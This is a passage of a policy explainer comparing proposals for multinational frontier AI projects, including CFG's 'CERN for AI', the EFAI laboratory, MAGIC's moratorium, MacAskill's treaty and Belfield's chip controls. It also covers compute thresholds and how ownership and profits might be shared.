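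The project would work like a private company. About seven founders with proven research judgement would lead a staff of around 3,000 in several cities, and governments would deal with them only through national envoys. The company would buy roughly half of the members' existing AI sector for about $25 billion, including teams from Mistral and Cohere, and would largely disregard how those firms are organised. Leicht's reason is that the firms have not come close to the frontier, and that top researchers will not join what looks like a continuation of them. Tan and colleagues would build their company out of the same firms and leave each with a national role.

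Most of the engineers would come from American laboratories and bring their former employers' methods, a practice Leicht calls "somewhat legal industrial espionage". He expects it to become less effective as the laboratories keep more secrets from their own staff. The project would also need American AI agents at first, because agents already write and run much of the code in frontier laboratories. However, Anthropic limits the use of its most advanced models for building other frontier models. Leicht would set aside $3 billion to buy access to foreign agents for the first 18 months, after which he hopes the project could use its own.

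Leicht is skeptical of the Blueprint's reliance on new research directions. Only one approach has produced frontier models so far, and it uses enormous amounts of compute. If a better one exists, he expects a company with plenty of compute and talent to find it first. One of his examples of an effort unlikely to succeed is LawZero, the laboratory founded by Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the Blueprint.

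In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests testing the coalition on something cheaper before it spends $500 billion on a joint project. Members would pool their control over chip-making machines, memory chips, energy and industrial data, and use it to bargain for access to American models. If Washington broke up the coalition one member at a time, they would find out before spending the money. If they held together but still got no access, they could use the same alliance to build advanced AI themselves. guywj concedes that the Netherlands has gained almost nothing from ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, because the United States can retaliate in security, finance and trade. A broader coalition might withstand retaliation better, but nobody has tried it.

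Leicht himself does not yet recommend the project. He told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he still prefers a division of labour. The United States would build the models, and its allies would supply what they are good at, including data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access. He would change his mind if Washington blocked such deals and politicians in the middle powers truly wanted the project. *Against Comparative Advantage* questions this preference. Its author served on a British government taskforce that decided against funding a national model, "BritGPT", and now worries that such advice resembles what the World Bank told South Korea before the country succeeded in steel.

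### Staying a few months behind

A much cheaper strategy is to follow the frontier by adopting open-weight models or copying each advance soon after it appears. Besides the risk that governments will stop the release of dangerous models, Abecassis and colleagues see three problems. Developers can restrict what others do with an open model, as Meta did by prohibiting most military uses of Llama. A model is expensive to train and cheap to serve, which favours whoever leads the market and may make the lead permanent. And a follower has to keep subsidising its developers while its businesses work with inferior tools and the leaders reinvest their profits.

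Newer evidence weakens the point about licences. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists recent Chinese models such as Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5 as open for unrestricted use. But it also reports that Meta offered Muse Spark, its April 2026 model, only through its own servers, which strengthens the point about releases. A developer can stop releasing weights without a government ordering it to.

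Leicht argues more broadly that a project that follows the frontier would be either useless or unnecessary. If the US government restricts access to frontier models, followers cannot see what to copy, and second place will not protect them. If the models stay available, followers can import the best ones and save the expense of building their own. He adds that an independent laboratory four months behind the frontier would cost almost as much as one at the frontier. If it released its weights, the US government would object that terrorists and hostile states got every dangerous capability four months after the Americans did, and that American companies had only four months to sell it.

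Leicht sees some value in a model behind the frontier, which companies could, for example, adapt to data they don't want to share. But he would leave such a model to ordinary economic policy, because he thinks a joint project that misses the frontier is not worth starting. Abecassis and colleagues expect even an unsuccessful partnership to leave behind trained researchers, datasets and infrastructure, although they agree that only frontier models would end the dependence.

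The best reply to Leicht is that countries can temporarily lose access to frontier models, as happened in June, when Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* notes that OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 remained on sale and that open models only months behind were still available. It expected modest short-run economic harm that would compound only if the restrictions lasted. A project that trails the frontier would provide insurance against such interruptions, which a country might want even if it normally imports the best models.

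The value of the insurance depends on how far behind the follower is. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. They lag further in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute, puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported six to seven. The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot look up.

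Measuring the gap between open and closed models in months can make it look smaller than it is. The lag is the time since a closed model first did as well as the best open model does now. In June, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 on an index of general ability. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), it matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but Fable 5 scored 60. The lag doesn't show how long an open model will take to reach 60. AISI makes the same reservation about two closed models that made an unusually large jump in hacking ability in April.

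The gap may not matter for much commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth. So a follower would have been a good substitute for most customers in June, but a poor one for those who used Mythos 5 to defend critical software.

The reply to Leicht is weaker against a lasting cut-off. How much weaker depends on the value of a few months' lead, which Leicht told 80,000 Hours may be small at first. If American AI discovers a new material a few months before anyone else's, but a factory needs 24 months to make anything from it, the lead hardly matters. But as automation shortens that cycle, each early discovery helps produce the next one sooner, so the advantage compounds.

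Even a country that wants the insurance may not need a joint laboratory to train models, because it can download Chinese ones. An article in Lawfare calls for "AI latency", a strategy in which a coalition maintains a permanent centre of expertise in adapting the leading open models. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, concludes that states outside the United States and China can "for now" get strategically sufficient AI without developing frontier models. This depends on open models continuing to catch up.

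The middle powers cannot control whether Chinese developers keep publishing their models' weights. If the developers stopped, the coalition would still have the models already released, but it would fall further behind with each new closed model. To continue without new Chinese weights, it would have to train its own models from scratch, which would cost almost as much as the frontier project it had hoped to avoid.

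## What is a "CERN for AI", and what has Europe set up?

European politicians and researchers use the phrase "CERN for AI" for different things. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, uses it for a public laboratory that would build trustworthy AI models. In February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, called a programme of large data centres "akin to a CERN for AI", according to EUbusiness. In both cases, states would pool money for equipment that none of them could easily afford alone. Members of the original CERN share much more than costs, however, and some of its rules suit AI badly.

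### How CERN works

Twelve states founded CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. They wanted to stop European physicists from leaving for America and to give a divided continent a common project. Each member pays a share of the budget based on its national income, averaged over several years. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs that members contribute each year.

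Every member state has one vote in the CERN Council, regardless of how much it pays. Most decisions need only a simple majority, although the Council tries to get close to unanimity. The Council approves the research programme and the budget and appoints a director-general, who runs the laboratory.

CERN owns and operates the accelerators. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider, is a ring 27 kilometres long. Universities and institutes from around the world do most of the physics. They form collaborations, help pay for and build the detectors, and analyse the data at their own institutions. Many are in countries that are not full members, including the United States.

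CERN's founding convention bars it from military work and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Its best-known by-product is the World Wide Web, which began there in 1989 as a way for physicists to share information. CERN gave the software away in 1993.

### Which parts of the model suit AI

CERN's formula for contributions is the easiest part of its model to apply to AI, since governments can split any bill in proportion to national income. But CERN gets nearly all its money from governments, while most of the money in AI is private. The formula doesn't determine what a company should get in return for its investment.

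A council of member states could also govern an AI project, but it would have to work much faster than CERN's. CERN's Council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and the collider started in 2008. Under Belfield's schedule, an AI council would have to decide on a new cluster every one to two years. Its decisions would also divide the members more, because a vote on releasing a model that can break into computers might give one state power over another, which a vote on which particle to look for rarely does.

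The analogy with CERN's shared machine is weaker than it first appears. Physicists who want to use a Large Hadron Collider have to go through CERN because nobody can buy one, whereas any company with enough money and, where necessary, an export licence can buy AI chips. A collider also produces data that only trained physicists can use, and they use it to write papers, while a training run produces a model that companies and armies can use directly. States that share a data centre fairly could therefore still disagree over who gets the model.

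The rule on publication is the hardest to transfer because, as Belfield points out, a frontier model has military value, which particle physics largely lacks. If an AI project published its weights, rivals would get the same model as the countries that had funded it, and the project could not undo the release. A project that kept its weights secret could still publish much of its safety research and many of its methods, but it would have to vet its staff, guard its buildings and turn away some visiting scientists, which would make it less open than CERN.

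CERN worked with Soviet scientists during the Cold War, but its Council ended cooperation with Russia in November 2024 because of the invasion of Ukraine. An AI laboratory would have to decide from the start whether to exclude countries for political reasons.

### The Centre for Future Generations' plan

CFG published *Building CERN for AI* in January 2025, a week after OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, their data-centre programme. The plan proposes a laboratory to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and speed up applications that benefit society. The laboratory would not have to compete with the leading companies immediately. CFG wants it designed so that it helps Europe's economy and security from the start and could one day advance the world's most capable systems.

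Trust is central to CFG's economic argument. European companies trail American ones in adopting AI by 40% to 70%, and CFG thinks they would adopt more if they had European systems they could rely on. Part of its evidence is a finding by the consultancy Deloitte that organisations which see AI's results as reliable are 24% more likely to adopt it. This finding is weak support for building a new laboratory. Organisations may trust AI because they already use it, and the finding does not show that they care where a model was built.

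CFG's 2024 report, *CERN for AI*, put the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion over the first three years, and the 2025 plan keeps that estimate. The EU, member countries and strategic private partners would provide most of the money. The laboratory could also earn income by licensing its technology and renting out computing capacity. The annual budget would be €10 billion to €12 billion, roughly a tenth of what Leicht thinks a frontier project would need. CFG argues that the company with the most money will not necessarily win, and cites the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with relatively modest resources.

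#### How the laboratory would do research

Despite the reference to CERN in its title, the plan is modelled mainly on ARPA, the American defence research agency that created the forerunner of the internet and is now called DARPA. Such agencies hire unusually able programme directors, give each an ambitious problem and let them spend money with few restrictions. Under CFG's proposal, a director would have three months to develop a plan and defend it before independent experts. Approved programmes would run for five to seven years, with reviews at agreed points.

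CFG expects most programmes to fail, but thinks the laboratory would be worthwhile even if only about 10% reached their goals, provided the successes were important enough. At least a quarter of computing and staff spending would go to basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model, because quick commercial projects might otherwise absorb the money. The rest would pay for training large models, applying them to problems such as running electricity grids, and developing hardware.

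Programmes would follow one of two tracks. Most of the less sensitive programmes would be spread across universities, companies and computing centres in several countries. Permanent teams in a secure central facility would almost always handle work with possible military or criminal uses, with little outside collaboration. This division is also politically useful because many members could host some of the research, even though only one could host the central site.

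Five to seven years is reasonable for basic research but very long for training models. A programme that began in 2025 would end between 2030 and 2032, after several generations of chips. The laboratory could use CFG's reviews to change a programme's course, but it would have to do so often to keep up.

#### Who would control it

National political representatives would sit on a Member Representative Board, which would have the final say on strategy. CFG prefers them to scientists or business leaders because AI has become a geopolitical matter. CFG argues that a board that looked neutral would only encourage governments to use their influence behind the scenes. Companies would advise but have no executive power.

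The laboratory's managers would run it from day to day, because CFG worries that governments with too much say over individual programmes would favour their own industries. Its example is the European Space Agency, where a council of member states sets strategy and a director-general runs operations.

Two independent expert boards would report to the member states' representatives:

- The Mission Alignment Board would check that the laboratory keeps to its purpose. It would also write a Responsible Governance Plan, which would lay down in advance what extra controls come into force once models reach certain levels of capability. For example, a dangerous enough model might require more staff to hold security clearances.
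- The Scaling and Deployment Board would help the managers write a Safety and Security Framework, with rules for releasing models and protecting them from theft. Together with the director of security, it would then make sure that the staff follow those rules.

The member states' representatives would have to approve both documents, so the boards could give politicians independent advice but not overrule them. CFG has a sound reason for agreeing on thresholds early, which is that governments are more likely to accept a burdensome restriction before they know which model it will delay. However, a board of the same governments could presumably rewrite the plan when a threshold came close.

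#### Members, models and legal form

CFG would admit countries outside the EU from the beginning. The founders could include Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area, as well as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The last three have centres of AI research in London, Zurich and Toronto, and could contribute substantial sums. CFG notes that Canada had already agreed to pay €99.3 million to join Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme.

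Later applicants could join at one of two levels. Full members would vote and could use the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay much less and get only low-risk research and products that run in the cloud. A company from a full member could still lose access if it had worrying ties to an untrusted government.

The most important departure from CERN concerns the models themselves. CFG would release them in three ways, depending on the danger:

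1. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models, so that small companies could build on them for free.
2. If publication became too risky, it would license the weights to qualified firms that helped to fund its programmes. These firms would sell products based on the models.
3. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models to itself and answer users' requests from its own computers, through a new product team.

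CFG's laboratory would therefore be most like CERN while its models were weakest. As the models approached the frontier, the laboratory would become more like a company owned by governments. This partly answers Tan and colleagues' complaint that a "CERN for AI" has the wrong incentives for making products, because licensed firms, and eventually the laboratory itself, would have customers. But in the third stage, a hospital in Lisbon would again depend on a data centre elsewhere. Portugal's government would at least have a representative on the board that controls the laboratory, which no ally had at Anthropic in June.

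CFG recommends setting up the project as a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU can create for its research programmes under Article 187 of the EU treaty. CFG bases this on an analysis it commissioned from The Good Lobby, a non-profit. A Joint Undertaking would be accountable under EU rules, but CFG thinks it could still act with some of the speed of a start-up.

### Shared supercomputers

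Europe already has a Joint Undertaking for computing, EuroHPC, which buys and runs supercomputers that researchers and companies in many countries can use. The Commission presented a package of measures for AI in early 2024, and that June the EU amended EuroHPC's founding regulation to let it also run "AI factories", supercomputing centres for training models. This suggests that a Joint Undertaking can be adapted within months when governments agree.

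These centres share machines much as CERN does, but they do not produce a joint model. They are also small by the standards of the leading companies. A Council of the EU document says that even the most advanced AI factories, with up to 25,000 chips, will be able to develop only mid-range models.

Von der Leyen's "CERN for AI" was meant to fill that gap. The European Commission (2025) announced "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, which public and private investors would finance. It planned four at first, but by November 2026 the number had risen to seven, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. The Commission wants companies of every size to be able to train models there. Each customer would presumably keep its own model, so customers would share computing facilities more than they would do joint research.

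### The European Future AI Initiative

Europe also plans a shared laboratory, though a much smaller one than CFG proposed. At a technology summit in Paris on 2 December 2026, seven EU states and the Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), the successor to the Frontier AI initiative of November 2025. The laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That would be about a year and a half after the first initiative, which is quick for a European institution but about as long as a generation of AI chips lasts.

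*Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, describes a non-profit laboratory based on open science. It would take on research that is too long-term for venture capital and needs more computing and engineering than universities can provide. Its aims include keeping talented researchers in Europe, which was also one of the reasons for founding CERN, and producing ideas for new European companies.

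| | CFG's plan | EFAI |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | EU and EEA states, with Britain, Switzerland and Canada | Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland |
| Purpose | Trustworthy general-purpose AI, one day at the frontier | Long-term research "beyond large language models" |
| Money | €30–35 billion over three years | More than €1 billion to start; private partners have pledged €800 million over five years |
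| Computing | Central facility and hubs in several countries | States plan to give access to public machines, for 100 million GPU-hours a year over five years |
| Results | Open, licensed or kept in-house, depending on the danger | Open science |
| Legal form | Joint Undertaking | European Digital Infrastructure Consortium |

EFAI's starting budget is about a thirtieth of CFG's and close to what CERN's members pay in a year. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so 100 million GPU-hours a year would require about 11,400 chips running continuously, a ninth of the chips in one gigafactory.

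The official announcement of EFAI describes something closer to a research institute than a supplier of frontier models. The laboratory would add to Europe's existing AI companies, which governments should continue to support, and would look beyond the large language models those companies sell. Telecompaper instead describes EFAI as a laboratory for frontier models that would reduce reliance on American and Chinese suppliers. EFAI's founders are in effect betting on new research directions, as Abecassis and colleagues do. Leicht's objection that a company with far more computing power may succeed first also applies to EFAI, and open publication would help that company build on EFAI's discoveries.

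Even if the laboratory succeeds, it will not soon protect its members from another order like the one in June 2026. Its research would take five years to produce useful results, which is too late to help a company that loses its model before then.

The choice of private partners also shows how hard independence is. The two named in the announcement are Schwarz Digits, part of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and AMD, an American chip designer. AMD's money doesn't make the laboratory American, but its advanced chips fall under the export rules of the same Commerce Department that cut foreigners off from Claude. If Washington stopped deliveries, EFAI could keep using chips already installed in Europe but would struggle to get new ones.

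#### What the legal form settles

EFAI was not yet a legal body on the day of the launch. The founders want to make it a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium, or EDIC, and the Commission promised to speed up the approval. An EDIC lets a few willing EU states run a digital project together without waiting for the others. The European Commission's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium launches today to strengthen digital sovereignty in education* describes one in which eight states develop shared digital services for education.

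The 2022 EU decision that created this form sets some of the rules on control. At least three EU states must take part. An assembly of members adopts the budget and appoints a director. Companies and non-EU countries can join if the consortium's statutes allow it, but the EU states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the others pay. The Commission attends without a vote but can veto decisions on activities funded by EU programmes it manages.

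The rule on majorities matters for EFAI because private partners appear to be providing most of its initial money. If Schwarz Digits and AMD became members, they could not outvote the governments. But partners can have influence without votes, because a laboratory that depends on companies for €160 million a year will be reluctant to offend them. CFG saw a similar danger in governments favouring their own industries, and proposed keeping companies in an advisory role.

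The statutes have to specify how the EU states divide the votes among themselves, and who owns the infrastructure, the intellectual property and any profits. Non-profit status limits what the partners can take out of the laboratory, but it does not determine who owns a patent or a model's weights. It also lets spin-off companies make money from the results, which is one of the founders' aims.

"Open science" also needs a definition. A laboratory could publish only its papers, or its papers and code but not its model weights. The difference may hardly matter for early research. But if EFAI ever trained a model that could find serious flaws in software, its members would need something like CFG's three stages, which would be easier to agree on before such a model existed.

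Scientists will also have some say. Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS, sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

#### The eight companies' agreement

That week in Paris, President Macron and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, also announced an agreement among eight European companies, including Mistral, Airbus and BMW. The companies promised to work together on projects to speed up AI development in Europe, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reports. The projects could bring in up to €150 billion a year, according to Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026). This agreement among companies is easy to confuse with EFAI, which is a research laboratory that states are founding with private money.

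### Canada's agreements with Europe

CFG wanted three countries from outside the EEA as founders, but none of them is among EFAI's seven countries. Canada has still moved closer to Europe in other ways. It formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany in February 2026, four months before the American order, and joined the EU's supercomputer network that autumn.

Joining the network is the more concrete step towards sharing machines, but members do not always get time on them. Britain, for example, joined only the research-funding part of EuroHPC in 2024. Even full access would give Canadian developers only computing power for their own models, not rights to anyone else's.

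The alliance with Germany could matter more for a joint laboratory. As a founder of EFAI, Germany could argue for Canadian membership. The 2022 decision would allow Canada to join, but the founders would have to provide for this in the statutes, and EU states would always hold most of the votes.

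## Would anyone else be allowed to train frontier models?

EFAI, CFG's laboratory and the companies that Leicht and Tan propose would add developers to the field. None of these plans requires anyone else to stop training, and their members could not enforce such a demand because the leading developers are subject to American or Chinese law. But some designs that include the United States would restrict or end frontier training outside the project.

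### MAGIC: one laboratory and a moratorium

The strictest design is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in a paper of the same name in October 2023. They argue that testing finished models is not enough, because a model's abilities can grow rapidly during training. They would therefore ban all training runs above a set size outside the consortium's single secure laboratory, and they suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. GPT-4, the leading model of that year, took about 20 times as many to train. Narrow systems that read medical images or detect fraud would stay legal.

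A footnote outlines a more gradual version with two thresholds. Training runs above the lower "Frontier Threshold" would be subject to audits and reporting requirements, and governments would prohibit runs above the higher "Horizon Threshold" by default.

Governments would enforce the ban by ordering cloud companies to refuse larger jobs. Hausenloy and his co-authors think this would require no new domestic monitoring, since cloud companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons. But some developers own their data centres and would be policing themselves. Later, signatories would keep a directory of AI chips and deny chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

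The laboratory would start with models about as capable as the best existing ones and redesign them so that people could understand them and limit what they do. It would build more capable models only after proving these safe. If it could not, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. No company could work like this for long, because safer designs carry a "safety tax", meaning they perform worse or cost more, so customers buy the unsafe product. A laboratory without competitors could use the safer designs anyway. The three authors concede that there is little evidence yet that such designs exist, and that a single laboratory would try fewer ideas than many would. They would accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, although it would be less secure.

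The laboratory's computers would have no connection to the internet. Staff would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and could not do similar work after leaving. Singapore is one suggested site, because it has good relations with both the United States and China.

Signatories would share the benefits whether or not their researchers worked in the laboratory. The first benefits would be scientific results, such as new medical treatments, which cost almost nothing to share with one more country. If the laboratory later built safe general-purpose systems, the signatories would also divide the economic gains.

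MAGIC would be open to any country, not only democracies, and the United States and China could champion it together. The moratorium requires this broad membership because if only democracies stopped training, China could overtake them. The paper does not examine whether governments would agree, but it suggests that the United States and a few others could begin with national bans and later turn them into a treaty.

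### "A Narrow Path": the ban comes first

Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, has since developed the idea. *Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a global cap on compute and gives the consortium the further task of preventing others from developing advanced AI illegally. ControlAI's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, has three phases:

1. Countries immediately pass laws and set up institutions that should stop anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years.
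2. International institutions keep those measures from collapsing because of rivalry between states or secret projects.
3. Researchers develop a science of measuring intelligence and ways to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

Under MAGIC, the laboratory and the moratorium start together, whereas under ControlAI's plan, work on powerful AI starts only once the ban is secure. ControlAI also wants countries to coordinate their response rather than have some impose it on others, which is hard to reconcile with rules written by a bloc of democracies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) likewise calls for international coordination, through a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI and leave people free to use today's applications.

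### MacAskill's licences and "good standing"

MacAskill proposes that democracies control the project and that training outside it require permission. Under the draft treaty Forethought published, a member could train a model with more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations only if the project approved the run and the developer let inspectors verify that the model was not gaining the ability to "meaningfully automate" AI research. The project could change the threshold as algorithms improved. MacAskill also describes this as a ban, so he presumably expects few approvals.

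The condition about AI research would be hard to apply now. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents was doubling about every month in autumn 2026. Developers outside any joint project already use their models to help build the next ones, and inspectors would have to decide how much more of this to allow.

Countries that did not join could still be "in good standing" if they showed that they had not trained above the threshold without permission and did not attack members, by hacking or otherwise. In return, they would get cheap but restricted access to the project's models, the right to trade in AI-related products with members, and a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members would also promise not to use AI to violate these countries' sovereignty, and would reserve some of the project's equity for them. Countries not in good standing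 would lose all of these benefits.

Most countries would give up nothing in this bargain, since they could not afford a training run of that size anyway. China matters most, and it would have to give up independent frontier development in return for access to models that an American-led project controls. The treaty offers more security than foreign customers of Anthropic had in June, because revoking a country's good standing would require two thirds of the votes, more than the United States has alone. But the treaty lists the right to buy chips at least as good as the H100 only among the benefits for members, so a country that obeyed the rules without joining would depend on the project's data centres.

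### Belfield's control through chip sales

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes limiting other companies by giving the partnership priority, and perhaps exclusive, access to the newest chips, rather than by banning them from training frontier models. As each new generation arrived, the partnership would pass its old chips on to licensed companies and public bodies in member states. Companies that stayed outside could train smaller models or build on the partnership's models, but their chips would always be a generation behind. Belfield thinks stockpiling would not let them keep up, because chips go out of date so quickly.

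A separate treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would apply the same method to countries. Its members would export large quantities of the newest chips only to states whose regulation of frontier AI met international standards. Belfield estimates these controls would affect only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips. A first registry would need reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC. Later chips could contain a processor that slows or stops them unless it keeps receiving electronic approval.

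AI companies have bought many more chips since Belfield wrote. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates that OpenAI had compute equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, 17 times as much as two years earlier. A rule on new sales would not affect any of these chips.

Still, such a rule would work faster than this suggests. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the chips sold in the next year will have about 1.5 times the computing power of all chips sold before then. If the partnership bought every new chip, everyone else's share of the total would fall to 40% after one year and 16% after two. That would take an immense budget, and the partnership's lead would grow more slowly if it bought a smaller share.

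The rule would also have to cover chips that companies design for themselves, such as Google's TPUs. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. The US government might also object, because it uses chips in diplomacy. The Next Web's *The US paid for a peace deal in Nvidia chips* describes their role in a settlement involving Armenia and in arrangements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Washington could not offer other countries the newest chips if it had promised all of them to the partnership.

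### How much time a monopoly would buy

MacAskill expects a monopoly to let the project slow down at dangerous moments, develop the safer uses of AI first, and guard the model weights more easily. He would like most of the slowdown to come after AI systems can do research themselves, because they could then do much of the safety work.

Besides restricting others, MacAskill would have the project fund training runs three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise carry out. The compute used to train frontier language models grows fivefold a year, so a run three times larger than any rival's is about eight months ahead of the trend, and one ten times larger is about 17 months ahead. He accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but thinks that is worth it for more control over its development, including the ability to stop and start.

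An allied monopoly would stop American companies from racing one another, but it would not bind China. The best closed models are a few months ahead of Chinese open-weight ones, and larger training runs might widen that lead. But a project that paused for longer than its lead would fall behind unless China had accepted the terms of good standing. MAGIC deals with this problem by including China, which makes the project much harder to set up.

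The restrictions would mainly affect a few American companies. MacAskill's project would hire one or more of them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. A company without a contract could presumably go on selling its existing models, but would need the project's permission to train a much larger one. That would be a heavy loss for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Under MAGIC, companies could build only narrow systems and small general ones. Belfield's partnership would reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to one. He warns that this would concentrate power, limit companies' freedom to experiment and encourage a single approach to pre-training.

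### Where to set the threshold

A training-compute threshold can be set above, at or below the frontier. If it is above, it affects only future models. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that a threshold below the frontier is the most cautious option but may burden many harmless projects. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) classes the Biden administration's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as above the frontier at that time, and the EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> as at the frontier.

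The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. The table shows how long it would take to reach each threshold if its chips ran at 40% of their top speed. The model counts come from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) for the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold and Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) for the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold.

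| Threshold (FLOP) | Proposal or law | Time on Colossus 2 | Models above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>24</sup> | MAGIC | 14 minutes | More than 24 by the end of 2024 |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | EU AI Act | 2.3 hours | 24 at the end of 2024; forecast of 165 by the end of 2028 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | Biden administration rules | 23 hours | Forecast of about 30 by the start of 2027 |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | MacAskill's draft treaty | 10 days | None on public record |

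Other proposals use the same numbers for different purposes. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would set a fixed training limit of 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP and also limit how fast anyone may run a model. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> and require safeguards from 10<sup>21</sup>, an amount of computation a single H100 could perform in about two weeks.

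#### How many models already exceed 10<sup>27</sup>?

The largest training run on public record was for xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations according to Epoch AI. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and developers seldom publish such figures. If compute continued to grow fivefold a year, the largest runs passed 10<sup>27</sup> around the end of 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* estimated about 10<sup>27</sup> for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and for an OpenAI model known as Spud, assuming that each company used 300 megawatts of chips for three months. So a few models have probably reached MacAskill's threshold already, and the leading companies' next models would need the project's approval.

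Outside estimates of training compute are too rough for enforcing a treaty. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train, but marks the figure as speculative and gives a probable range of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Inspectors would need the developers' own records or access to their data centres.

#### Better algorithms

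A compute threshold could also cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one, because compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was one of the largest models of early 2025, but in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* an Epoch AI analyst says he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

The larger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Researchers account for this with "effective compute", which counts an improvement in algorithms as if it were extra chips. Suppose that each year, better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third of what it was the year before. A model that takes 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> in three years and little more than 10<sup>24</sup> in six. A fixed threshold would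 therefore only delay outside developers.

The MAGIC proposal would require the laboratory's research to be vetted before it is shared, even with signatories, because a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model could also make the largest models far more capable. It would also lower the threshold over time. But Epoch AI expects the number of models above any given threshold to grow quickly, and concludes that regulators must either cope with many models or raise the threshold. Raising it would keep their workload manageable but may let dangerous models escape oversight, while lowering it to catch those models would leave regulators with many more developers to watch.

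A lower threshold also makes violations harder to detect. Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> operations in ten weeks takes about 200,000 H100s and 300 megawatts of power, and Epoch AI already tracks data centres of that size with satellite images and building permits. Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> in two weeks takes about 1,000 H100s and 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial building could supply.

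## Who would own the project, its models and its profits?

If a joint project has a monopoly, its owners control the only legal source of new frontier models. Even without a monopoly, ownership usually determines who collects the profits and who may license or sell its models.

### Shares in a treaty organisation

MacAskill's project would be an international organisation with shareholders. It would own the models its contractors developed and any other intellectual property from the work.

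Under Forethought's draft treaty, the United States would hold 52% of the equity and the eight other founders 15% between them. The project would sell another 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Governments, companies and individuals could buy these shares, but only governments would get votes. The remaining 10% would go free to countries in good standing, with half divided equally and half by population.

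The table applies these rules to a project that costs $1 trillion and makes a profit of $100 billion a year. The cost is MacAskill's forecast for the largest training run at the end of the decade. The table assumes that all 193 members of the United Nations are in good standing and that the paying shareholders cover the cost of the free tenth of the shares.

| Country and status | Share | Cost of the share | Profit per year |
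|---|---|---|---|
| United States, founder | 52% | $578 billion | $52 billion |
| Average of the eight other founders | 1.9% | $21 billion | $1.9 billion |
| New Zealand as a founder, if the eight divide their 15% by size of economy | 0.2% | $2 billion | $200 million |
| New Zealand outside the project, in good standing | 0.03% | Nothing | $29 million |
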